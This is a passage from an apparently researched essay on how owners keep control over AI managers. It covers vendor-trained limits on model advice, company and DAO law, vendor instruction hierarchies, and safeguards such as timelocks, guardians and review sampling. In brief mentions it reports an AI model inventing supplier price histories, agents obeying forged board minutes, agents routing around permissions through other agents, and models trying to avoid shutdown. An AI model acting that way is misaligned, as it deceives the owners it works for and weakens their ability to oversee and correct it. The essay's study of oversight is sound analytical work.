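To test oversight, researchers would need to put a person in the owner's role. For example, they could plant ten bad decisions among an AI manager's ordinary ones and count how many the person notices and how many she vetoes before they take effect. They could then measure how much time and money she needs to reverse the rest. A manager that earns slightly less than the most profitable one might well be worth more to an owner if she can catch its mistakes.

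### Advice within the vendor's limits

Profit tests also don't isolate the vendor's influence on a manager's choices. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) studies that influence by asking models for business advice. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that using a commercial model involves "stacked delegation": the organization delegates judgment to an AI system, but the vendor has already set limits on that judgment.

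He describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, the organization writes its instructions and designs the work around it, and the individual user asks the questions and judges the answers. An organization that disagrees with the vendor's training can change only the second and third levels, so it can shift the model's advice only within the range that the training allows.

To measure the range, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, personal autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, a food company's tests show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the problem, or halt production until it finds the source. In each dilemma, one option, called the aligned option here, fits the goals that vendors publicly train their models to follow, such as preventing harm.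 The other gives more weight to profit, efficiency or competitive position.

Park presented each dilemma without pressure and with each of three kinds of pressure against the aligned option: a reminder of the duty to shareholders, a threat from competitors, or a financial crisis that would probably bankrupt the company within months. He collected 50 answers to each dilemma in each of the four conditions, or 4,000 per model. He counted a reversal when a model chose the aligned option at least half the time without pressure and less than half the time with it.

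Park tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama Base was trained only to continue text, while Llama Instruct had further training to follow instructions and behave as Meta intends. He left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas.

| | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
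| Dilemmas where it favored the aligned option without pressure | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tests of those dilemmas under pressure | 30 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| Reversals | 20 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Reversal rate | 66.7% | 8.8% | 25.0% | 1.7% |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, since they started out as the same model. But it doesn't show whether the cause is learning the vendor's values or learning to answer questions coherently. Llama Base had little preference to reverse. It chose the aligned option 49% of the time overall, and 58% in the ten dilemmas that counted. Even without pressure, a model that answered by coin toss would choose the aligned option in fewer than 25 of 50 answers about 44% of the time, so some of the 66.7% is probably chance.

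Neither commercial model reversed its advice in any test about physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. In that one test, Claude chose the other option in nearly all its answers under pressure. It never departed from the aligned option in the other 59 tests.

### How far a default has to move

Park also calculates how far a model's answers must shift before its advice reverses. If the model chooses the aligned option with probability p when there is no pressure, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is

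d = −½ × ln(4p(1 − p)).

For a model that chooses the aligned option 90% of the time, this is −½ × ln(0.36), or about 0.51 nats. Nats measure how easily an observer could tell the new pattern of answers from the old one. For example, an evenly divided model is about 165 times as likely as one with a 90% preference to split ten answers five to five. The natural logarithm of 165 is about 5.1, or 0.51 nats for each of the ten answers.

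The required distance rises steeply as a preference approaches certainty. In Park's model, the vendor's training in effect limits the distance, in nats, that the organization can cover, and no prompt can reverse the advice if the required distance exceeds that limit. An owner can calculate the required distance from the formula, but she can't tell whether it is within the limit, because nobody outside the vendor can observe the limit and the vendor may not know it either.

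Park proposes using a model's default answers to predict whether it can change its advice. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama Instruct reversed under at least one kind of pressure in four of the ten dilemmas that needed a shift of less than 1 nat, and in none of the nine that needed more. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the aligned option in every answer without pressure, so Park's formula gives the same estimate for both. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini reversed 15 times as often. An owner therefore has to test a model under pressure to find out whether it will change its advice.

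### Whose interests come first

The dilemmas offered only two options. In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama models to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight decisions, including cutting costs, paying dividends and moving a factory. All five had plausible requests. Each model gave 400 rankings.

Llama Base put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Llama Instruct, the same model after further training, put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Park converted the rankings into weights and measured how far they were from treating all five groups equally. The distance was 0.316 for Llama Base and 0.300 for Llama Instruct, so the further training changed which groups the model favored but made it only slightly less partial.

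An owner would find this kind of influence harder to detect than a refusal. The teapot shop's owner will eventually ask why if her agent won't sell a product, but if it slightly favors customers in hundreds of decisions about refunds and delivery charges, she may see only a lower profit. Anthropic suspected something similar when its office shop, which used a different model, gave away many discounts.

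### Lost control or protection for others

Park interprets his results as showing that organizations lose control. Managers remain responsible for their decisions, but a vendor they can't instruct has ruled out some options. The vendor can change the limits in its next update, so Park recommends repeating the tests whenever the model changes. In the earlier hold-up example, the teapot shop's owner protected herself with a fallback model whose weights are public. But Llama Instruct, whose weights are also public, reversed in fewer than one in ten tests. The owner would have to retrain such a model, not just download it, to escape its developer's limits.

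A more favorable interpretation is that the limits protect customers and the public from the owner. In many of Park's dilemmas, the company's interest conflicts with that of people who have no say in its decisions. Human employees have limits too. A food safety manager may refuse to keep production running even when the company is short of money, and few people would call this a loss of legitimate control.

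Suppose the lead in one pottery's glaze is rising but still below the legal limit, and the teapot shop's agent stops selling those teapots overnight. The owner loses a night's sales and can put the teapots back on sale in the morning, while a customer can't undo lead poisoning. But the law permits the sale, so the owner would ordinarily decide. The vendor has made that decision for her without knowing anything about this pottery, and it doesn't bear the cost of the lost sales. Vendors publish rules for their models, which give an owner some warning, but she has no vote on them.

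The results on physical safety and honesty fit the protective interpretation well. The results on third parties don't, at least for GPT-5 mini, which gave way most often when the harm would fall on outsiders. The rankings don't either, because putting customers ahead of shareholders in a decision about dividends doesn't protect anyone from danger. The limits seem to combine safeguards most people would want with preferences an owner could reasonably reject.

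Park also suggests that some organizations may welcome the limits. If two departments disagree about safety and speed, they can settle it by using a model that always puts safety first. He expects such organizations to delegate more of their disputed decisions to the model and gradually lose the ability to resolve them internally. He has no data on this, but if he is right, an owner could easily give up residual control without deciding to.

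His claim that better prompting can't solve the problem goes further than his evidence. He deliberately kept the prompts simple, and the three kinds of pressure gave the models no new information about the danger. News that a food company is nearly bankrupt, for example, is no reason to think its food is safer. A model that keeps its advice despite this news might still change it after learning that the laboratory had mixed up its samples. An owner with a good reason to overrule her manager would usually have that kind of information. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently to the same pressure.

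The models in Park's experiment only gave advice, which the organization could ignore. An AI manager carries out its own choices, so the vendor's limits matter more. A model's advice may also be a poor guide to its conduct. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the honest option in all 600 of its answers to honesty dilemmas under pressure, while the larger and newer Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories for its suppliers in Vending-Bench. The two models and settings differ in many ways, and Opus 5.5 may have suspected that its suppliers were simulated. Still, honesty is more obviously at issue in a dilemma with two labeled options than in a long negotiation over the price of water. To find out whether her agent would report a duplicate shipment, the teapot shop's owner would learn more by having a pottery send one than by asking the agent.

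## What company law, DAO law and AI vendors' rules say about the last word

An owner who discovers that her AI agent has hidden a duplicate shipment can overrule it, at least in law, because an AI manager has only the legal authority that people delegate to it. But the law also holds someone liable for the agent's mistakes, and the model's vendor has its own rules about whose instructions take priority.

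### Human directors

Suppose the teapot shop belongs to a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, and every director must be a natural person (a human being, not a company or a program). California and Nevada have the same rule, according to the legal blog post *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

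Only directors can sit on a board's committees, so an AI can't join those either. The statute doesn't require officers, such as a chief executive, to be natural persons, so a board could try giving an agent that title. This would hardly change who is in control, because the board could take the title back, and holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove the directors without giving a reason. The teapot shop's owner is presumably its only shareholder and director, so she holds both powers.

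The rule puts a human in charge but doesn't require her to check the agent's work, so she could sign whatever it drafts. The statute does limit how far ahead she can sign. A director's written consent must take effect within 60 days after she gives it, and she can revoke it until it does. However, she could still sign a new batch of consents every two months without reading them.

A careless director might be personally liable, but Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The wording assumes that a person wrote the report, so it is unclear how well it protects a director who relied on an AI's report. Fagan (2026) thinks in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that directors should be able to rely on software they have good reason to trust, since nobody expects an accountant to check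 a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand. The comparison works for calculating sales tax but less well for deciding whether to sign a two-year exclusive deal, which has no correct answer to test the software against.

### Who answers for the agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under their control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that software doesn't agree to anything. Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI systems aren't agents in this sense.

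This probably wouldn't free the teapot shop from the pottery's deal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Fagan adds that it often makes no difference whether the law treats an AI as property or as an agent, because a company is responsible both for the tools it uses and for what it has authorized an agent to do. Cases in which the AI ignores its instructions are harder, but even then a court could blame the company for poor supervision.

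### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described a way to give a program a company of its own. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules by agreement:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
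3. She withdraws. The company now has no members, and nobody has an obvious right to change the agreement.

The program could then own property and sign contracts through the company. *Human Indignity* (2018) explains that this is attractive because it would need neither a new law nor a favorable court ruling.

Fagan sets out the case that an LLC can legally continue without members. Under the model statute on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. But the statute also lists the grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement can't change, such as fraud and illegality, and having no members isn't among them. This suggests that the agreement can waive the 90-day limit. New York's law is even more favorable, since it allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

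Delaware's wording is less helpful to Bayern's method. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a company without members dissolves unless somebody becomes a member within 90 days or another period set in its agreement. A supporter of the method could set a period of 500 years and argue that the company may operate until then. But the exception applies only if a new member eventually joins. It seems meant to let a company continue while it finds an owner, for example after a death, and not to let it operate without one indefinitely. Fagan concludes that companies without human managers are probably unlawful, or at best of uncertain status after the 90 days.

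The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has objected that such companies would help people evade responsibility and hide crimes. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports that no jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at these companies. Some states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have ruled out legal personhood for AI. These laws don't clearly block Bayern's method, because the legal person would be the company and not the program. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

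Even a valid company of this kind would be fragile. If the vendor retired the program, the company would still have to obey it, and nobody could amend the agreement. The company would also have no members whom a bank could call to confirm who speaks for it.

Somebody might also take over the program. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) calls an AI whose guardian has disappeared an "orphan", and argues that neither ownership nor guardianship works when no human sponsor can be found. Fagan proposes that the first party to gain access to an untraceable AI on rented servers and take custody of it should become its owner, so that somebody pays its taxes and looks after it. If the teapot shop's agent became an orphan, the freelance developer with the administrator password would have an advantage in claiming it.

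### Giving an AI the company's key

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Its human owners would be named in a public register, but AI systems would run it. The human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key with what the proposal calls "owner" permissions. The key would let the manager spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's own if and only if it was signed with valid permission.

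The register could also show other businesses what each AI may do. Today the pottery has to guess what the teapot shop's owner told her agent in private. If the register showed that the agent could commit the shop to no more than $2,000, the pottery's software would reject the agent's signature on a larger two-year deal within a second.

This protects the owner only if she keeps the main key and gives the agent limited permissions. In the proposal, the AI manager has the main key. Arbel and colleagues want it to have something to lose. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, they argue, so an AI that controls an A-corp's assets has a reason to avoid fines and lawsuits, and to share its permissions only with AIs whose goals are compatible with its own. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and close.

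If this works, it solves one problem for owners but creates another. The AI managers discussed so far have no obvious use for the business's money, but a manager that needs the money for its own goals has a reason to oppose paying it out to the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner might take everything as dividends and close the A-corp, or might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals as a kind of salary. The owner would need her own key, or a court order that the A-corp's bank would follow, to take the dividends against the manager's wishes.

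The owner would normally be liable only for what she had invested. If she put $20,000 into an A-corp and it caused $100,000 of damage, the victims could be left $80,000 short. Courts can already make owners pay more when they have given a company too little money for its risks, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to use this power readily. They also expect governments will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AIs that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration beforehand.

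### Keeping a human company on top

Brensing's "proxy agency" model uses two ordinary companies. An AI runs the operating company day to day. A holding company owns it, serves as its director, bears the ultimate liability, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A human controls the holding company. Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta because, unlike Delaware, they allow a company to be a director. A pilot in Cyprus is in development.

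Brensing runs a project that campaigns for AI rights. The model restricts the human as well as the AI. Half the net profit goes to research, legal work and political advocacy, partly for the recognition of artificial entities, and the operating company keeps the rest. Changing the stated purposes requires a public procedure with outside review. The person with the veto would therefore have no profit share to motivate her, much like the board of a nonprofit.

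Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, would automatically suspend the AI's authority and put the holding company in direct control, but somebody would have to notice the crime first. Independent auditors would visit once a year, which is infrequent for a manager that makes dozens of decisions a day.

Critics of legal personhood for AI, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, have warned that companies would use it to avoid liability. Brensing replies that the holding company stays liable and that courts can also hold the people behind it liable if they use the structure to avoid their obligations. But the holding company has limited liability too, so in an ordinary case a victim could collect only from the two companies' assets, not from the owner's savings.

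An owner who wants the last word is safer with the proxy model than with an A-corp because a human keeps the veto. The proxy model also needs no new law. It is in substance a parent company with a subsidiary, a structure many businesses already have.

### When voting makes someone a partner

Members of a DAO with no legal form have much less protection than the owners of these companies. In US law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Suppose a DAO owes $5 million and has only $1 million. Its creditors could try to collect the remaining $4 million from the one member they can identify, and she would have to recover the other members' shares from the owners of anonymous wallets.

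US courts have begun to consider whether token holders are partners. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO for offering illegal trading in digital assets. The founders had transferred the business from a company to the DAO a year earlier, partly hoping to escape regulation. When the regulator settled with the founders, it reasoned that anyone who had voted with Ooki's tokens was a member of an unincorporated association and personally liable for its debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from voting. The DAO never answered the lawsuit, and in June 2023 a judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and close its website. The judgment was against the DAO alone, so the court didn't decide whether an ordinary voter would be liable.

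In Samuels v. Lido DAO, a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that held the tokens. In November 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claims against three of the firms to proceed because the complaint plausibly described them as partners who took part in running Lido. He dismissed the fourth firm because the complaint said too little about what it had done. The judge hadn't yet ruled on the facts, so the decision doesn't establish that the three firms were partners. It suggests that a holder who helps run a DAO is at greater risk of being held liable than one who only owns tokens.

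This gives small holders another reason not to vote. In the earlier example, a woman with 0.01% of a DAO's tokens gained two cents from reading an average proposal. If voting on it added a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay $100,000, the expected cost would be ten cents, five times the benefit.

Statutes can remove this risk by giving a DAO a legal form. Arbel and colleagues mention Wyoming and Tennessee, whose laws recognize organizations that make decisions through a "consensus algorithm". Wyoming's 2021 act treats a DAO as a kind of LLC, so its members aren't normally liable for its debts. The act lets a program manage the DAO, though its original version required that the program be updatable. It also dissolves a DAO that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. Legal dissolution wouldn't have protected BarnBridge's users, however, because the program would still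 have had permission to take their money.

In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. This form also protects members from liability, and Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt it in 2025. These laws make voting less legally risky, but they don't make it worth a small holder's time.

### Where a customer ranks

AI vendors publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026, and OpenAI's are in its *Model Spec*, which it revises often. Both put the vendor first and its business customers second:

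| Priority | Anthropic | OpenAI | In the teapot shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | Anthropic | OpenAI's own rules | The vendor |
| Next | Operators, who build products or services on the model | Developers | Whoever writes the agent's standing instructions |
| Next | Users | Users | Customers who chat with the agent |
| None | Documents, search results, emails | Quoted text, output from tools | The pottery's email |

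The order isn't absolute. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions without asking for reasons. But an operator can't turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it serves. The teapot shop's owner could have her agent discuss only teapots, but she couldn't have it deceive customers in ways that harm them.

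Her rank depends on her role, not on what she owns. If her page of instructions is the agent's system prompt, she is the operator. If she rents the agent from a platform such as Pion, the platform may write the system prompt, and the model may then treat her as a user. She would rank third, below the AI vendor and the platform, even though she owns the business.

Both documents also deal with decisions nobody has settled in advance. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for would forbid if asked. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should stay within an agreed scope, including limits on costs and side effects. A model that followed either rule well would probably leave the pottery's two-year deal for the owner to decide in the morning. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, which supports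 the owner's right to change her mind on Friday.

These rules are the vendors' aims, and the models don't always comply. Documents are supposed to have no authority, yet the agents at *The Wall Street Journal* believed forged board minutes and gave everything away, though that version of Claude predated the constitution. Park's measurements of how models respond to business pressure also suggest that an owner can't infer a model's limits from its vendor's published aims.

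### When the vendor withdraws the model

A vendor's business terms matter most when the vendor stops serving a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage rules or create a security risk. Anthropic's documentation promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That might give the teapot shop's owner enough time to test a replacement, but she may not hear of the notice if it goes to an inbox that only the agent checks.

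Notice can be much shorter in practice. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Two months later, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored one for paying subscribers after complaints. Businesses using those models through OpenAI's API kept access for longer.

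Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Arbel and colleagues note that one reason was the risk that models would try to avoid being shut down. The commitment doesn't help a customer, because she can't run a model that Anthropic keeps in storage.

### Laws that bind the vendor

Governments also regulate vendors directly, which can change how much control a customer has. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the business that uses the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents make this division less effective, because each party needs information that another has. The strictest duties apply only to uses the Act classifies as high-risk, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that orders teapots.

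The EU AI Act would probably treat an agent that hires and fires people as high-risk, because its high-risk list includes recruitment and dismissal. The Act requires that a human be able to override a high-risk system's decisions and stop the system, but the EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's oversight rules suit software designed to work largely without people. If an AI manager at a café interviews 40 applicants and recommends one, the owner can reject that person but probably won't reconsider the other 39.

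"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes a US discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A vendor that had to pay when an agent harmed a supplier or a customer would have a good reason to restrict what agents may do. It might require a human signature on long contracts, in which case the pottery's offer would wait for the owner. Or it might stop its models from negotiating such contracts at all, even for an owner who wanted them to.

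## Which safeguards have kept owners in control

An owner can set limits at the bank, in the email system or in the agent's logins so that her AI manager has to ask before it signs a long contract. She doesn't have to wait for a vendor or a legislature to do this. DAOs have used similar safeguards for years, so there is a record of what these have stopped and what has got past them, but for AI managers there are mostly proposals.

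### Timelocks

A voting period doesn't help if nobody looks at the proposal, and neither does a timelock, which delays execution after approval. In the first of the two 2023 attacks on Indexed Finance, members had two days to vote down a proposal to take the last $92,000. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, a person who had spotted the proposal demanded a share of the proceeds to keep quiet. The attacker apparently refused, so the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor, who appealed to his 30,000 followers. Members, who learned of the attack only because the blackmail failed, then defeated the proposal by about $90 worth of votes.

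Timelocks also slow good decisions, including emergency repairs, so Stake DAO's *Protocol Timelock* lets a guardian stop new deposits immediately while customers continue to withdraw their money. Changes still wait at least 48 hours.

The teapot shop could use the same principle. If every email were delayed by two days, the shop would lose the pottery's offer, which expires in the morning. But a two-day delay before the agent can pay a new bank account would do little harm, and the owner could still freeze all payments immediately. The bank should enforce the delay, because an agent that controls its own timelock can shorten it, as the attacker did at Term Finance.

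### The attack on Reserve

Reserve is a platform for tokens backed by baskets of other assets. One of these tokens, hyUSD, had been dormant for over a year when, on 4 February 2026, an attacker proposed replacing two of its main programs with an unverified one. If the proposal had passed, the attacker could have taken about $80,000 in deposits, plus all the governance tokens that people had staked (locked up) to vote on how hyUSD was run.

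According to Hypernative's *How Reserve Secures a DTF Ecosystem Built on Decentralized Control* (2026), the company's software automatically alerted ABC Labs, Reserve's main developer. ABC Labs looked up the proposer's address and the new program, and warned token holders on Telegram. The holders staked enough tokens to outvote the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours.

Reserve's rules provide for a guardian, but token holders stopped this attack by outvoting the attacker. They had more time than they needed, because Reserve's default schedule allows two days before voting, three days of voting and three days before execution. BonkDAO's members had six days and lost, so the main difference was that somebody at Reserve was watching.

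The alert also had to contain the right information. ABC Labs had built a monitoring program that reported that a proposal existed but not what it would do. The newer alerts rank proposals by the harm they could cause, and ABC Labs is more suspicious of major proposals that nobody has discussed on the forum first. In *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026), Hypernative points out that BonkDAO's treasury had never before paid the wallet that emptied it. The teapot shop's owner could ask her bank to text her whenever the agent tries to pay an account for the first time.

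An engineer at ABC Labs reviews every alert. The company expects this to become impossible without AI as it goes from watching dozens of DAOs to hundreds or thousands. The case is also a weak test, because the attacker stood to gain little. An attacker with $4 million to spend on votes might not have given up so quickly.

### Guardians and their critics

A guardian can act faster than voters. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 emergency interventions at blockchain projects. Containing the problem typically took about 30 minutes when a small group of key holders acted, 60 to 90 minutes when an appointed committee did, and days to weeks when it went to a vote. These times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude any period before anyone noticed the problem.

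Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers by adding three costs: the lasting cost of trusting someone with the power, the expected loss before the holder acts, and the disruption when they do. Suppose a DAO has a 10% chance each year of a theft that takes $200,000 an hour. One key holder could stop it in half an hour, while a committee would need an hour and a half. The committee's extra hour would add $20,000 a year to the expected loss. If both would cause the same disruption, the members should choose the committee only if avoiding dependence on one person is worth more than $20,000 a year to them.

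The usual objection to guardians is that they become the new holders of control. In 2026, the foundation behind Gitcoin moved the DAO's liquid assets, without a vote, to a wallet that any four of five trusted signers can control. Gitcoin's *Treasury Protection & Governance Transition* explains that a public proposal would have revealed a weakness to attackers before anyone could fix it. It also argues that the foundation's rules allowed the transfer because no money was spent. Votes could previously move the money directly, but now they only instruct the signers. Gitcoin admits that the arrangement would be unacceptable if it were permanent, but gives no date for ending it.

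Guardians may also use their power for matters that aren't emergencies. A proposal at Obol would let two of three committee members cancel decisions, partly to reduce spam and spare delegates some work. The committee would also judge whether a revised proposal was different enough to be resubmitted early. At Sky, formerly MakerDAO, the founder said emergency changes were needed to prevent a takeover. According to Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*, critics objected that insiders had rushed the changes through with little explanation.

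One way to limit guardians' power is to give them only a veto. A proposal on the voting site Tally would let a shared wallet cancel decisions during the timelock but not make or execute any. The wallet could cancel a decision only on certain grounds, such as a clear attempt to drain the treasury or a difference between a proposal's code and its stated purpose. A guardian who can block every payment can still demand something in return for letting one through. A veto can also come with the power to appoint people. Reserve has a wallet in which one party starts withdrawals and another can cancel them. Zellic's *Centralization risks*, part of a security audit, notes that the party that can cancel withdrawals can also replace the one that starts them. It could therefore put an ally in charge of spending.

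Another safeguard is an expiry date on the emergency power, but the power may expire before anyone needs it. When thieves attacked the currency exchange Balancer in November 2025, the team paused newer pools of money in time, but its power to pause some older pools had expired, and thieves stole from those. Renewing the power avoids this but can become routine. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which has been renewed repeatedly since 1948. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) raises the question of how ordinary voters should review or reverse emergency actions afterward.

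Because the owner of the teapot shop is asleep when the pottery writes, she could let her accountant act as a safeguard in her place. He could hold any payment or contract for 48 hours but not approve one, and the hold would lapse unless she renewed it. He could do little harm beyond delaying an order, but he would want a fee for reading email at night.

### Separate proposers and approvers

Several 2026 designs extend Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing from approving to AI agents. *ContextNest* (2026) applies it to the documents that agents rely on. In its stricter mode, nobody can approve a version they wrote, and the server enforces this rule regardless of what the user's software does. If the teapot shop kept its instructions this way, the agent could draft a change, but someone else would have to publish it.

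*AgentCity* (2026) lets agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work, but only humans can set the rules for evaluating agents. Under this division, a system like Skyfall's Steve-001 could decide which agent handles a form but not how the owner measures the system's performance. This division is clearer than asking the system to decide which changes are "major".

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes a design in which one agent proposes an investment, others simulate it and vote on it, and another carries it out. As at Anthropic's office shop, the benefit depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes from the proposer. Suppose 10% of a manager's proposals are bad. If a checker misses a fifth of the bad ones, it approves bad proposals amounting to 2% of all proposals. If it runs on the same model as the manager and misses four-fifths, that share rises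 to 8%.

Agents can also get around the separation by asking each other to act for them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent without permission to do something may ask one that has it. The second agent may comply because it assumes that somebody has approved the request. They recommend checking permission again at every important step. The agent that pays the teapot shop's bills should therefore look for the owner's approval in a record that the purchasing agent can't edit.

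### Spending caps

A cap limits losses even when nobody is watching. One of Reserve's wallets delays every withdrawal by four weeks and releases no more than 1% of the total token supply in any four-week period. BonkDAO's attacker took about 5% of the supply at once. A similar cap would have limited the first payment to about a fifth of that, and the four-week delay would have given members time to react. However, an honest project that needs 5% of the supply also has to wait months.

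The shop's $2,000 limit per order is weaker, because the agent could place 20 orders in a day and spend $40,000. A weekly limit of $5,000 would prevent this, but it would not prevent the pottery's two-year deal. The owner needs a limit on the length or total value of a contract to prevent that.

*Artificial Id* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority by type of action, time, budget and risk, and giving it credentials of its own. For example, if the agent has its own bank card, the owner can cancel that card and still use her account, but if the agent uses her card, she has to cut off her own access to stop it.

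### Reading 40 decisions out of 2,000

An approval threshold makes the agent get the owner's approval before taking any action above a certain size. Suppose the teapot shop has grown, and the agent now makes 2,000 decisions a day, counting every reply, price change and refund. The owner has time to read 40 of them. If she picks them at random, she has a 2% chance of seeing any particular mistake.

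Reid and colleagues recommend letting automatic rules handle decisions that are low-risk and reversible, and sending people those that are unusual, high-impact or hard to undo. Suppose the owner can recover 90% of the money when a mistaken decision is easy to reverse and nothing when it is hard to reverse:

| Kind of decision | Number a day | Amount involved in each | Permanent loss if wrong | Total at risk |
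| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, hard to reverse | 10 | $400 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Large, easy to reverse | 20 | $150 | $15 | $300 |
| Small, hard to reverse | 170 | $10 | $10 | $1,700 |
| Small, easy to reverse | 1,800 | $1 | $0.10 | $180 |

The shop could permanently lose $6,180 a day if every decision were wrong. Reading forty random decisions would cover about $124 of this on average. If the owner instead reads the forty with the largest possible losses, she covers $4,400, or 71%.

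Almost all of this comes from reviewing the first ten decisions. Reviewing the other 30 adds only $400, so she could use those 30 reviews to look for patterns instead. Suppose the agent grants 20 unjustified refunds of $10 every day. The shop loses $73,000 a year, although each refund is far below any approval threshold. If she reads 30 random decisions from the 170 that are small and hard to reverse, she will see three or four of these refunds on an average day. She might take one for a kindness to a customer, but several in one sample suggest a problem. She might also find the problem with less reading by checking the weekly total of refunds.

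Sorting can also fail if the agent does it. An agent that describes the pottery's deal as a $1,500 order puts it in the wrong row of the table, whether or not it meant to. The amounts should come from the bank, and something other than the agent should check each contract's length and total value. Even then, sorting by money would miss a rude reply that loses a good customer, as well as anything the agent failed to do.

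The owner's attention is also limited. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex, and they recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If a 41st important decision arrives, the system should make it wait, pause less important work or find another reviewer. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests. If the owner catches only six out of ten planted errors, her reading of the ten largest decisions protects about $2,400 a day, not $4,000.

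### The right to leave

An exit right lets owners who lose a vote leave with their share of the business. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how this happened when Nouns DAO split in 2023. A large fraction of its holders moved to a new DAO and took a proportional share of the treasury. The new DAO then let each of them withdraw their own part.

An exit right reduces what a hostile majority can take. Suppose an attacker holds 10% of the tokens of a DAO with $20 million and wins a vote to take everything. If all the other members leave first with their share of the treasury, they take $18 million and the attacker gets $2 million. But this protects only members who notice the vote and have time to leave. At Reserve, people who have staked tokens typically need 7 to 30 days to withdraw them, while the default delay before execution is three days. The long withdrawal period exists because the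 staked tokens insure other users against losses, but it makes leaving a poor defense against a bad vote.

Exit rights can be expensive for those who stay. If a token sells for $60 and entitles its holder to $100 from the treasury, buyers can make $40 by joining and immediately leaving. The DAO may then have to sell investments or abandon projects to pay them. Feichtinger and colleagues add that members may be unable to leave with a share when a DAO controls something indivisible, such as the settings of a lending platform.

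The right is more useful to investors in an AI-run fund than to the teapot shop's owner. She has no co-owners, so she can exit only by selling or closing the shop.

### Control that changes hands

The economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that it can be best to let control depend on how a business is doing. Suppose an investor puts $80,000 into a café. The woman who runs it has no savings, but running it is worth $30,000 to her in addition to any money it makes. The investor receives all the money:

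| | Good times | Bad times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor receives if the café stays open | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Investor receives if it closes | $100,000 | $80,000 |

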